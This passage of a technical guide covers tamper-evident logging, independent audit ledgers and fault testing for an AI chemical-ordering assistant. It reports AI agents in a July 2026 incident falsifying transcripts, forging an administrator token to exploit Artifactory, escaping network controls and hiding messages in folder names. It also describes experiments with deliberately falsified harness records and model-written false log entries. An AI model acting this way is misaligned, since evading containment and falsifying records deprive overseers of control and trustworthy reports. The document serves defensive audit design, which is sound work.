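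The laboratory supplier needs a log of refusals, mode changes and context checks that would expose such an attempt. The log also has to expose the supplier's own edits, because the supplier has a motive to change it in a dispute with a customer or a regulator.

### What an entry holds

Suppose a user asks for a nerve agent recipe, the model refuses, and the guardrail's flag restricts the session. Seven minutes later, the conversation service finds a forged approval in the stored history. The log might contain these entries:

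| Field | Refusal | Mode change | Context check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,071 at 14:02:11.3 | 4,086 at 14:02:11.6 | 26,520 at 14:09:40.3 |
| Versions | Hashes of the weights, system prompt and guardrail | Hash of the rules for changing mode | Hash of the list of trusted sources |
| Input digest | Hash of everything the model read | Hash of the guardrail's flag | Hash of the altered turn |
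| Output digest | Hash of the reply | Hash of the signed command | None, because the model received nothing |
| Decision | Refused | Normal to restricted | History rejected |
| Reason | restricted_topic:nerve_agent | guardrail_flag:4071 | code_mismatch:turn_2 |
| Authority | Refusal policy, version 12 | The guardrail's signature on the flag | Context policy, version 4 |

The digests keep customers' questions out of the log, but an investigator can still use them to confirm that a saved transcript is the original. The versions show which policy applied at the time, even if it has since changed.

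A refusal is ordinary text, so some component has to classify it as a refusal. The log entry should name that component, since the classification can be wrong. Each component should also sign the entries for its own decisions. Otherwise, as Brömme warns, a compromised system could suppress the real message and record a harmless substitute.

The authority field matters most when someone relaxes a restriction. In that case, it should contain the safety officer's signature on that exact command, much like the operator's signed mission in Chepuri and Srivastava's robot system. A name alone proves little, because anyone who can write to the log can enter one.

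*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a similar log for AI agents. Each entry has separate fields for the action the model proposed and the action that ran, so an approved order for two litres that went out as 20 litres would be easy to spot. The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some AI companies may forbid customers to store it.

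Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for a particular guardrail check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search on the structured field returned only that entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, and they caution that some of the improvement came from the search software.

### A chain of three entries

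To link the entries, the software computes a hash for each one that covers its content, its number and the hash of the entry before it. The result is a *hash chain*. Here is a short one, with invented hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refused a request for a nerve agent recipe | 0000 | 5e2a |
| 2 | Moved the session from normal to restricted | 5e2a | 91c7 |
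| 3 | Rejected an order because the session was restricted | 91c7 | c40d |

Suppose an intruder changes entry 2 to "kept the session in normal mode". Its content now hashes to 2b68, which doesn't match the 91c7 stored beside it. If the intruder also updates the stored hash, entry 3 still refers to 91c7, so the link between the two entries is broken.

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, keeps a chain like this. It adds a row for every message it accepts or rejects and every tool call it allows or denies. A checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and whether it is a missing row, a wrong link or altered content.

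Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

An intruder who understands the design can change an entry without being detected. After changing entry 2, the intruder recomputes entry 3 with the new link, which gives it the hash e815, and every check then passes. On a longer log, the intruder recomputes every later entry too. The Flight Recorder took about 48 microseconds to record an entry, so rebuilding a million entries at that speed would take about 48 seconds. The supplier could do the same to hide a mistake.

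The only sign of the rewrite is the final hash, which changed from c40d to e815. The change can be detected only if someone outside the supplier's control recorded c40d.

### Checkpoints held by someone else

A *log checkpoint* is a signed summary of the log at one moment, held by someone other than the log's writer. It contains the latest hash, the number of entries and the time. Suppose the supplier sends a checkpoint to an outside auditor after entry 3. If the supplier later produces a log in which entry 3 has the hash e815, the auditor can show that the supplier originally signed c40d. The auditor can't forge the supplier's signature, so the supplier can't plausibly claim that the auditor faked the checkpoint.

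Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by recording a second, internally consistent version of the history. Their software detected all ten attempts to substitute it when it had an outside record of the original, but never detected the substitution without one.

Entries are exposed until a checkpoint covers them. Two replies a second could easily produce 50 log entries a second, because the conversation service checks every stored turn each time. With a checkpoint every minute, the supplier could rewrite up to:

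50 × 60 = 3,000 entries

A checkpoint every ten seconds would reduce this to 500. Any delay in delivering the checkpoint adds to the total.

Some decisions shouldn't wait even that long. Brömme suggests protecting high-impact events individually and routine ones in batches. When a safety officer lifts a restriction, for example, the ordering tool could reject orders until the auditor confirms a checkpoint that includes the officer's command. This might add a second or two to an action that is already slow and rare.

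A checkpoint shows that an entry existed by the time the auditor received the checkpoint, but not that the entry is true. It also can't restore rewritten entries, so the supplier needs a second copy of the log on a system that its ordinary administrators can't change.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

Suppose a customer wants proof that the log contains a particular refusal. With a simple chain, the auditor has to recompute the hash of every entry from that refusal to the latest checkpoint. A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The supplier puts this last hash, called the *root*, in the checkpoint.

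Take a log of eight entries, and write H(1–2) for the hash that covers entries 1 and 2. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the supplier provides the entry and three hashes: H(4), H(1–2) and H(5–8). The auditor then computes:

1. H(3–4), from entry 3 and H(4)
2. H(1–4), from H(1–2) and H(3–4)
3. the root, from H(1–4) and H(5–8)

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, the log contains entry 3. This is an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

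A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the auditor has H(1–4), the root from when the log had four entries. The supplier now presents a root for eight entries, along with H(5–8). If H(1–4) and H(5–8) together produce the new root, nobody has changed the first four entries. Logs of other lengths may need more hashes, but the proof stays short.

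Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach built a log of this kind in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that nobody trusts the log's operator and that auditors regularly demand both kinds of proof. For a log of 80 million events, their system could prove that a given event was in the log with about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

The Flight Recorder instead builds a separate tree for each batch of entries, usually 100, and chains the roots together. If M is the root of the current batch's tree, the value it publishes is:

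R(new) = H(M, R(previous))

An inclusion proof then needs only seven hashes and the previous published value. But to check that no batch is missing from a log of a million entries, an auditor has to follow 10,000 links.

If a batch doesn't fill the tree, the Flight Recorder repeats the last entry. Three entries A, B and C therefore give the same root as the four entries A, B, C and C. This is one reason a checkpoint should include the number of entries it covers.

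### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who breaks in 50 seconds after a checkpoint finds 2,500 entries that no outsider has confirmed. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect such entries in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). A simplified version works like this:

1. The logging machine and a trusted second machine share a secret key.
2. The logging machine uses the key to compute a message authentication code for the first entry.
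3. It hashes the key to make the next key, then erases the old one.
4. It repeats this for every entry.

The intruder finds only the current key. Hashing it gives all the later keys, so the intruder can forge new entries. But nobody can run the hash backwards, so the intruder can't compute a valid code for an altered version of any of the 2,500 earlier entries. This property is called *forward security*. The trusted machine still has the first key, from which it can compute all the others and check every code.

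This method depends on the logging machine erasing each key, including any backup copies. It does not protect against a dishonest supplier, who could keep the first key.

aiAuthZ and the Flight Recorder use plain hashes for their chains, so their unconfirmed entries are also vulnerable to an intruder. Bindschaedler and colleagues also accept the limit, stated by Schneier and Kelsey, that once an attacker fully controls the machine, nothing in the log can guarantee that new entries are true.

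### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

If a customer asks the supplier to delete their data, removing the customer's entries would break the chain. Kodathala avoids this in aiAuthZ by storing the encrypted content in each row but computing the row's hash from only the decision and a digest of the content.

When the retention period ends, a program blanks the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry that records the redaction. Every hash still matches because none covered the blanked content directly. The supplier could still show that it refused request 4,071 under version 12 of its policy, even though it could no longer read the request.

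A backup made before the redaction still holds the encrypted content, and aiAuthZ can't destroy the key because it encrypts everything with the same master key. The supplier could instead encrypt each customer's content with a separate random key. Destroying that key would make the customer's content unreadable in every backup, as long as no backup contains the key.

The Flight Recorder has a separate key for each event, so if an auditor needs three events out of a thousand, the supplier can hand over just those three keys. But the software derives each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret, so anyone with the master secret can recreate a deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that deleting the event keys alone isn't enough, and they don't claim that their method satisfies European data protection law.

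The digest can also reveal content the supplier meant to erase. If a message contained only a phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one matched the digest. To prevent this, the supplier can add a long random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the encrypted content, and erase both together.

### Who should hold the checkpoints

An *independent witness* is an outside organisation that signs the supplier's checkpoints. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed and signs the next only if a consistency proof shows that the older entries are unchanged. This stops the supplier from showing one log to a regulator and another to a customer, as long as both require the same witness's signature. With three witnesses, the supplier could require signatures from any two, so the log can continue if one witness is offline.

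*Write-once storage* refuses to overwrite or delete a file until a set date. If it holds the entries as well as the checkpoints, it can supply the original after someone rewrites the working copy. Kodathala suggests storing aiAuthZ's latest hash this way or in a public log, but aiAuthZ only makes the hash available, so the operator has to send it there. An administrator could save a second, false checkpoint next to the real one, so the storage company's own record of when each file arrived matters.

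A *public blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can quietly change an old record. The Flight Recorder publishes a checkpoint there for each batch, containing a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root but no log content. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 of these transactions on a test network, then converted it to dollars at assumed prices. One checkpoint would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $0.0023 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

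At one checkpoint a minute, the supplier would send 1,440 a day:

| Where the checkpoints go | Whom an outsider has to trust | Cost per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | No measured figure | Both sides must accept the witnesses before a dispute |
| Write-once storage | The storage company | No measured figure | The supplier controls what it uploads |
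| Ethereum | The network | About $9,900 | Price |
| Cheaper network | The network and its link to Ethereum | About $3.30 | An outage delays checkpoints |

Bindschaedler and colleagues rate public logs and timestamping services as cheap, but didn't build or measure either. They recommend a hash chain with write-once storage for internal audits, and a public log or timestamping service for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. They think a blockchain is worthwhile when the two sides of a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

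Even with a blockchain, an outsider has to know in advance which account belongs to the supplier. Otherwise the supplier could keep two accounts with different histories and reveal whichever suits it. The supplier also still has to produce the entries themselves. Since it already knows its likely opponents, it would do better to ask regulators, insurers or large customers to act as witnesses, and to keep a full copy of the log in write-once storage.

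Customers can also hold evidence. aiAuthZ issues a receipt for each message it accepts, as a QR code that identifies the user and the message. In Kodathala's tests, an average of 94% of receipts could still be verified after changes such as compression, cropping and screenshots, and none of 25 forgeries passed. But the receipt uses a message authentication code, so one meant for a court should carry a digital signature instead.

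The log needs very little computing. The Flight Recorder takes 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and each entry uses 512 bytes instead of 272. At 50 entries a second, it needs about 2.4 milliseconds of computing per second and 2.2 gigabytes of storage a day, plus space for any full transcripts the supplier keeps. These timings come mainly from synthetic data on one computer. The researchers also replayed real records from a coding agent, but those contained only 38 events.

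### What the rules require

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. At the supplier's rate, six months of logs would take up about 400 gigabytes.

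These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chemical-ordering assistant may fall into neither group, but the Act is still a useful guide to what a regulator might ask for.

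Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other cryptography. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, an opinion piece on a European Commission discussion site, argues that the Act nonetheless requires records that a third party can verify without trusting the operator. Its author makes a tool that produces such records. The argument is a good reason to build a tamper-evident log, but the Act's text doesn't contain that requirement.

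Technical standards will supply the details. If a company follows a *harmonised standard*, formally recognised by the EU, regulators presume that it meets the matching part of the Act. Two logging standards are in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that describes the technical features of an AI logging system, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that ties logging to the Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the first had reached its final draft and the second had gone out for comment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

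CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, has drafted an *AI trustworthiness framework* under which logs should let an authority verify that a running system conformed to the version placed on the market. The version hashes in each log entry would let the authority compare what was running with the approved release. The framework is due for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first postponed duties apply.

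If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the company to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a supplier of dangerous chemicals, that could be far longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a missing guardrail verdict would need a log entry.

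## Checking that the log is complete

The supplier's log could omit an important order even if its hash chain is unbroken and an auditor holds every checkpoint. If the software never writes an entry for that order, all the hashes will still match. The software can also write an entry that is false from the start, and the chain will protect it just as it protects the true ones.

Financial auditors test separately for completeness and for *occurrence*, which means that the recorded events happened. A hash chain or signature shows only that the entries haven't changed since the software wrote them, so it isn't evidence of either.

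### Valid hash chains on false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hash chain on aider, a coding agent whose harness writes the record of each run. The researchers made the harness falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, with the claim that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because the harness had computed it over the falsified content.

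They also surveyed the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework wrote the log and the checksum itself. A language model made these judgements, citing a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no such record in any of them. People rechecked only the one verdict on which the two models differed. The survey left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

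### How often readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a false record. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses work on 14 coding tasks, then copied 115 of the records and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, added one, or edited one, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. Each reader judged one record at a time, without knowing whether it had been altered.

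| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged so many unaltered records that its warnings would be hard to act on. The researchers had revised the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't reliably pick out the false one, so clumsier forgeries would be easier to notice.

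Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether each aider record was faithful, neither Claude nor DeepSeek could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones.

The same models correctly identified the software fault in 74–91% of runs. But they overestimated how much of their evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model's confident and correct explanation of an incident is therefore weak evidence that the log is complete.

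### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings. At each of these points, Dai and colleagues put a *second writer*, a component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. The test environment logged every program that started and every file that changed. Together these logs formed a ledger that the harness could not edit.

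A program then divides the ledger and the harness's record into small units, such as one reply or one tool result, and compares them in both directions:

- If a unit is in the ledger but not in the record, the harness omitted it.
- If a unit is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or rewrote it.

A harness also writes some text of its own for good reasons, such as error messages, so the program needs a short list of exemptions. Dai and colleagues ran three main tests on records the program had not seen before:

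| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The second row is the best evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before those records existed. When the program compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, it flagged all of them, so the zero does not mean that the rules were too lax to flag anything. The count in the third row relies on a later correction. The original scoring script misread one harness's database format and found only three of that harness's eight omissions, while the corrected script found all eight.

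The ledger also exposed all 28 of the lies that aider's hash chain had missed.

### Calls missing from SWE-agent's records

The comparison revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, or includes an argument SWE-agent doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another. The record it saves omits both the rejected reply and the rejection.

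In 28 runs of the unmodified software with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, across 19 runs. The model had sent 21 of them alongside other calls, and another 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. Even the automatic comparison, with its preset thresholds, flagged only 15 of the 19 runs.

SWE-agent had rejected most of these calls without running them, so the gaps mainly hid attempts. Attempts still matter for safety. An investigator would want to know if the supplier's agent had tried to order a restricted chemical, even if the harness rejected the call because of its format.

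Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records from all five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. But a reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is one of the 33.

### What the ledger missed

Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write 100 false entries that would pass the program's check. The program caught all 65 that contained new wording. The other 35 repeated something the model had said earlier in the run, and all of them passed because the program checked only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. The supplier could similarly make one real refusal count as forty by repeating it in the log.

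A stricter rule lets each ledger entry confirm only one entry in the record, except for tool results, which a harness may legitimately store twice. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, when the attacking model knew about the rule. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

A ledger can also contain false information. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the model's side of the ledger recorded the false result. The environment's side had logged the *exit code*, a number a program returns to indicate success or failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in the 14 runs where the result was not changed. The supplier needs records on both sides for the same reason. If a database wrongly listed a restricted chemical as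 harmless, a proxy would record that listing exactly as it received it, and only a record of what the warehouse shipped might expose the error.

The proxy can't log the last tool result of a run, because that result never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the main test changed a result like this. The study covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, under one operator, and did not test missing refusals. The proxy should record a refusal like any other model reply, but nobody has yet measured how well the comparison works on safety logs.

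### Claims that records can settle

Suppose the supplier tells a regulator, "Our assistant never acts on a dangerous request." Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check a statement like this until it names the records that would settle it. A claim is *auditable* if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy and its version;
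2. the actions and the period it covers;
3. the records it needs, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the rule for deciding.

An auditable version of the supplier's claim might be "In November, the assistant never sent an order from a session in which it had already refused a request under version 12 of the refusal policy." The records would be the agent's log, which the harness writes, and the log of a gateway that every order has to pass through. A different team runs the gateway. This claim is much narrower than the original, since it doesn't cover, for example, harmful advice or dangerous requests that the assistant failed to refuse.

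The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers, and each action followed the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records show that one such action broke the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must say which record is missing.

### Forty refusals and one order

The supplier's signed log for November shows 40 refusals, each in a different session, and no tool calls in those sessions. Every hash and checkpoint is valid. But the gateway's log shows one order from one of the 40 sessions, nine minutes after the refusal.

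The agent may have placed the order by a route that the harness doesn't log, or the harness may have dropped the entry. An employee may also have used the agent's account to complete the order by hand. The same problem arises in Zhao and colleagues' original example, where a firm's signed log lists three emails from its agent but its mail gateway recorded four. The account is shared, so the gateway's log doesn't show who sent the fourth.

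| What the auditor has | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that block orders after a refusal | Undecidable | Any record of what happened |
| The signed log, with 40 refusals and no tool calls | Undecidable | An independent record of orders |
| The signed log, and one order at the gateway from a shared account | Undecidable | A record of which program sent the order |
| The same, with proof that the agent sent the order | Contradicted | Nothing |
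| The signed log, and a complete gateway log with no orders from the 40 sessions | Undecidable | An independent record of refusals |

In the last row, the harness could have left out a forty-first refusal. A refusal causes no outside action, so it never reaches the gateway, which would have recorded an order from that session as an ordinary one. To support the claim, the supplier also needs a second writer between the harness and the model, like the proxy in *Hearsay*.

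### The proof

Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of reading the agent's log alone can do better. Consider two possible histories of November:

- In history A, the agent refuses 40 requests and places no orders.
- In history B, the agent refuses the same 40 requests, places one order after a refusal, and leaves it out of the log.

The log is identical in both histories, so any fixed rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Undecidable" is the only verdict that is wrong in neither, because "supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" in history A.

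Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders do not help, because the omitted order is missing from the entries they protect. Zhao and colleagues cite the 28 false aider records as a practical example.

One forbidden order can contradict the claim if the auditor can establish that the agent sent it. But to support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any forbidden order, including ones that nobody suspects.

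The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate, that the audited party can't alter its records, and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The last assumption is reasonable for emails but less so for refusals, since invented refusals would make the supplier look careful. The impossibility result still stands without it, because allowing for invention would only make the claim harder to support. Zhao and colleagues made up the email case for teaching and have not tested how often auditors using the method reach the right verdict.

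### Approving the exact order

Suppose the supplier changes its policy so that a safety officer can approve a single order after a refusal. The officer clicks "approve" in the assistant's chat window, and the agent's log records the click. The entry shows that someone using the officer's account pressed a button, but not what they approved, and the agent itself wrote the entry.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a stronger alternative is a *grant*, which a separate authorisation server issues and logs after a signed-in person approves the action. The grant must cover the action's *arguments*, the details that determine its effect. In the email case, these are the recipient and the attachment's hash. For the supplier, they would be the substance, quantity and delivery address, so a grant for two litres could not authorise twenty.

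The proof works here too. If the independent records don't show an approval with those details, they could be the same even if nobody had given one. In the email case, one message had a confirmation in the chat window but no grant in the server's log. If that log was complete, the missing grant contradicts the claim that a person had approved every email in advance.

That last condition matters for another email, because the server's log for the hour had been lost in a storage migration. A grant might have existed, so we can't decide the verdict for that email. The lost log is a separate fault to report.

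Zhao and colleagues warn that requiring officers to approve every order individually may encourage them to approve without thinking, so they allow one grant to cover a defined batch. Neither individual nor batch approval shows whether the officer understood what they were approving.

### Reconciling the records

The supplier can turn all this into a routine check:

1. **Choose a second writer for each kind of consequential action.** It should be a component that the action has to pass through. For orders this is the gateway, and for refusals it is the proxy in front of the model. For mode changes, the ordering tool can log each command it receives.
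2. **Give every event a number that both writers record.** A copied refusal then has either a duplicate number or one that the proxy never logged.
3. **Compare the records in both directions.** Matching totals are not enough. If the log omits one refusal and invents another, both records still show 40.
4. **Name the missing record.** "The gateway did not record which program sent order 4,113" tells the supplier what to fix.

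The agent must not be able to write to either record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

An entry can also exist but be too incomplete to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the result. One missing field can make a whole policy impossible to check, however many events the log contains. The paper also points out that a missing entry is ambiguous. If the supplier's log has no guardrail verdict, the guardrail may not have run, or it may have run without being recorded. Logging the start and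 end of each check would help to distinguish the two cases.

The supplier should expect harmless mismatches at first. Most of the 37 false alarms in the first *Hearsay* test came from the final tool result, which never returns to the model. If such entries were exempted by their wording, an attacker could include the exempt words in a false entry. Dai and colleagues dropped a draft rule for this reason and based their exemptions on the record's structure.

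The overhead is modest. The ledger needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it stored duplicates. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call.

### Privacy

Customers' questions can also leak from a proxy that logs every conversation. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the claim about November, the gateway needs to record the session number, time and sender, but not the customer's name. The proxy could store a hash of each reply and whether it was a refusal.

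In one *Hearsay* test, the comparison missed four alterations because the ledger kept line endings that SWE-agent's record had removed. With hashes, any such difference makes two copies of the same reply look unrelated, so both writers have to put the text into the same format before hashing it. A supplier that keeps only hashes also can no longer read what a missing reply said. It could keep the full text for a few days, reconcile the records every night, and then delete everything except the hashes and any unexplained cases.

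### Collusion and actions that bypass both writers

A second writer is useful only if whoever falsifies the log can't also change the second writer's record. Zhao and colleagues count a gateway run by another team as independent. That assumption is fair when the supplier is checking its own agent, but less so when a regulator suspects the supplier, because both teams answer to the same executives.

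The model's provider may keep its own copies of model calls, which the supplier can't alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their main test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. A customer that forbids its provider to keep conversations won't have this evidence. For orders, an auditor can start from the courier's and manufacturer's records and check that each order appears in the supplier's log, much as financial auditors compare a company's books with confirmations from outsiders.

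Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's records will not reveal an action that bypassed both. For example, if the supplier's agent used a web browser to order a chemical from another company, neither would have an entry. Zhao and colleagues say the evidence can't prove that no action bypassed every recorded path.

The supplier can make such actions much harder by blocking every network route except the ones it logs. Dai and colleagues did this in their main test by making the proxy the only way out, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. But none of those harnesses was trying to escape, and isolation can fail against agents that try, as it did in the July incident. The supplier should state in its claim which routes the records cover, and treat any unexpected delivery or invoice as a reason to look for a route the records don't cover.

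## Testing and verifying the whole chain

The supplier now has a signature check, a mode controller outside the model and a log with outside witnesses. Its engineers designed each one to respond to certain faults, and the most direct way to test them is to cause those faults on purpose.

Testers should do most of this testing in an isolated copy of the system, with its own keys and a simulated warehouse. The copy needs stronger isolation than the real system because the testers will switch off its safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment of this kind.

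### Breaking one invariant at a time

Each test follows the same steps:

1. With nothing broken, place an ordinary order and send a dangerous request. The order should go through and the request should fail.
2. Break one invariant.
3. Repeat the order and the request, and watch what the user receives and what the warehouse ships.
4. Undo the fault and repeat step 1.

It is tempting to skip step 1, but without it a system that rejects everything would pass every test.

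| Fault | Expected response | Evidence to collect | Failure that looks like success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one bit in a weights file | The server refuses to load the model | No weights in GPU memory, and no reply to a test question | The log contains a hash warning, but the model loads anyway |
| Sign a model after the signer's certificate has expired | The server rejects it but accepts a model signed before the expiry | Both verification results | The server rejects both because someone set up the test machine wrongly |
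| Install version 1 with its genuine signature | The server rejects it because it isn't on the approved list | A hash computed from the weights in memory | The status page shows version 3, which it reads from a settings file, while version 1 answers |
| Change "must approve" to "has approved" in a stored turn | The conversation service withholds the history and blocks the order | The exact text the model received | The model reads the forged approval but happens to refuse |
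| Stop the guardrail | The user gets the fixed safety page | The text that reached the user | The model refuses the test request, so nothing harmful gets out |
| Resend an old command to return to normal mode | The ordering tool rejects it | The result of a harmless test order | The controller's screen shows "restricted", but the tool accepts orders |
| Delete a log entry | The log no longer matches the auditor's checkpoint, and someone on call gets an alarm | The auditor's own copy of the checkpoint | The checker finds the gap only because the tester left the later hashes unchanged |
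| Cut the connection to the signature verifier | The server won't load a model until the check succeeds | Network records and the time of each load attempt | The server reuses an old "valid" result, and the dashboard stays green |

In several of these cases, one layer can hide the failure of another. Suppose testers stop the guardrail and ask for a nerve agent recipe. The model refuses, so they record a pass, even though the reply went out unscreened. A better test uses a harmless sentence that the guardrail's rules forbid but the model will repeat. If that sentence reaches the user, the system has failed open.

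After deleting the log entry, the testers should recompute the later hashes, as a competent intruder would, so that they can detect the deletion only by comparing the log with the auditor's checkpoint.

### Pairs of faults and shared causes

A system that handles two faults separately may not handle them together, and eight faults make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). For example, the ordering tool might reject a replayed command until a crash resets its command counter. The order of the faults can matter too, since the tool would still reject a replay sent just before the crash. The cut sets from the supplier's fault tree show which pairs to test first.

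The testers should also break things that several checks share. Setting a server's clock back a day might make an expired certificate valid again and let yesterday's messages pass the 300-second limit. Filling a disk might stop both the log and the guardrail. After each fault, the testers should count how many safety behaviours have weakened. If more than one has, their failures share a cause, and nobody should multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they fail together.

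### Recovery

A system can respond correctly to a fault and then go wrong when staff repair it. After each test, the testers should confirm that:

- sessions restricted during the fault stay restricted until a safety officer clears them;
- orders rejected during the fault don't go out automatically afterwards;
- the log shows when the fault began and ended;
- temporary test settings are gone.

Backups need their own test because restoring last month's backup may also restore last month's policy, list of approved models and command numbers. An engineer could accidentally cause the same effect as a rollback attack this way.

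### A working check with a way round it

The tests so far show whether a check catches a fault that reaches it, but not whether every action has to pass through the check. To find that out, a tester has to start from the warehouse and look for any way to get an order into it from a restricted session. They might call the warehouse's software directly, find an old copy of the ordering tool that is still running, or use a spreadsheet import meant for staff.

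OpenAI's account of its July incident describes a flaw in Artifactory, a service that gave agents controlled access to software packages. On 26 June, an agent sent a forged administrator token with an invalid signature to Artifactory's old token-renewal feature. Artifactory should have rejected it, but returned a new administrator token with a valid signature. A tester who tried forged tokens on every other part of the service would have found nothing wrong.

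On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked another agent's attempt to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out by exploiting parts of Artifactory, only a few days after OpenAI had removed the agents' shared password and blocked the known vulnerable paths.

The agents also rebuilt their message board, this time putting messages in folder names instead of in files. A test that checked only whether agents could leave notes in files could have passed while they were still communicating. Testers should instead check whether two agents can exchange a message by any means.

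Another route may still exist however many attempts fail, but the supplier can reduce the number of possible routes, for example by giving the warehouse password only to the ordering tool. It can then give a skilled tester, or an AI agent in the isolated copy, full knowledge of the design and a fixed number of days to try to get an order out.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a check misses a fraction *p* of faults. The probability that it catches all of *n* independent, randomly chosen faults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

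*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

The row with one miss needs a slightly longer formula. The first two rows apply to the tampering tests by Jin and colleagues, which had no misses in sets of 10 and 100 trials.

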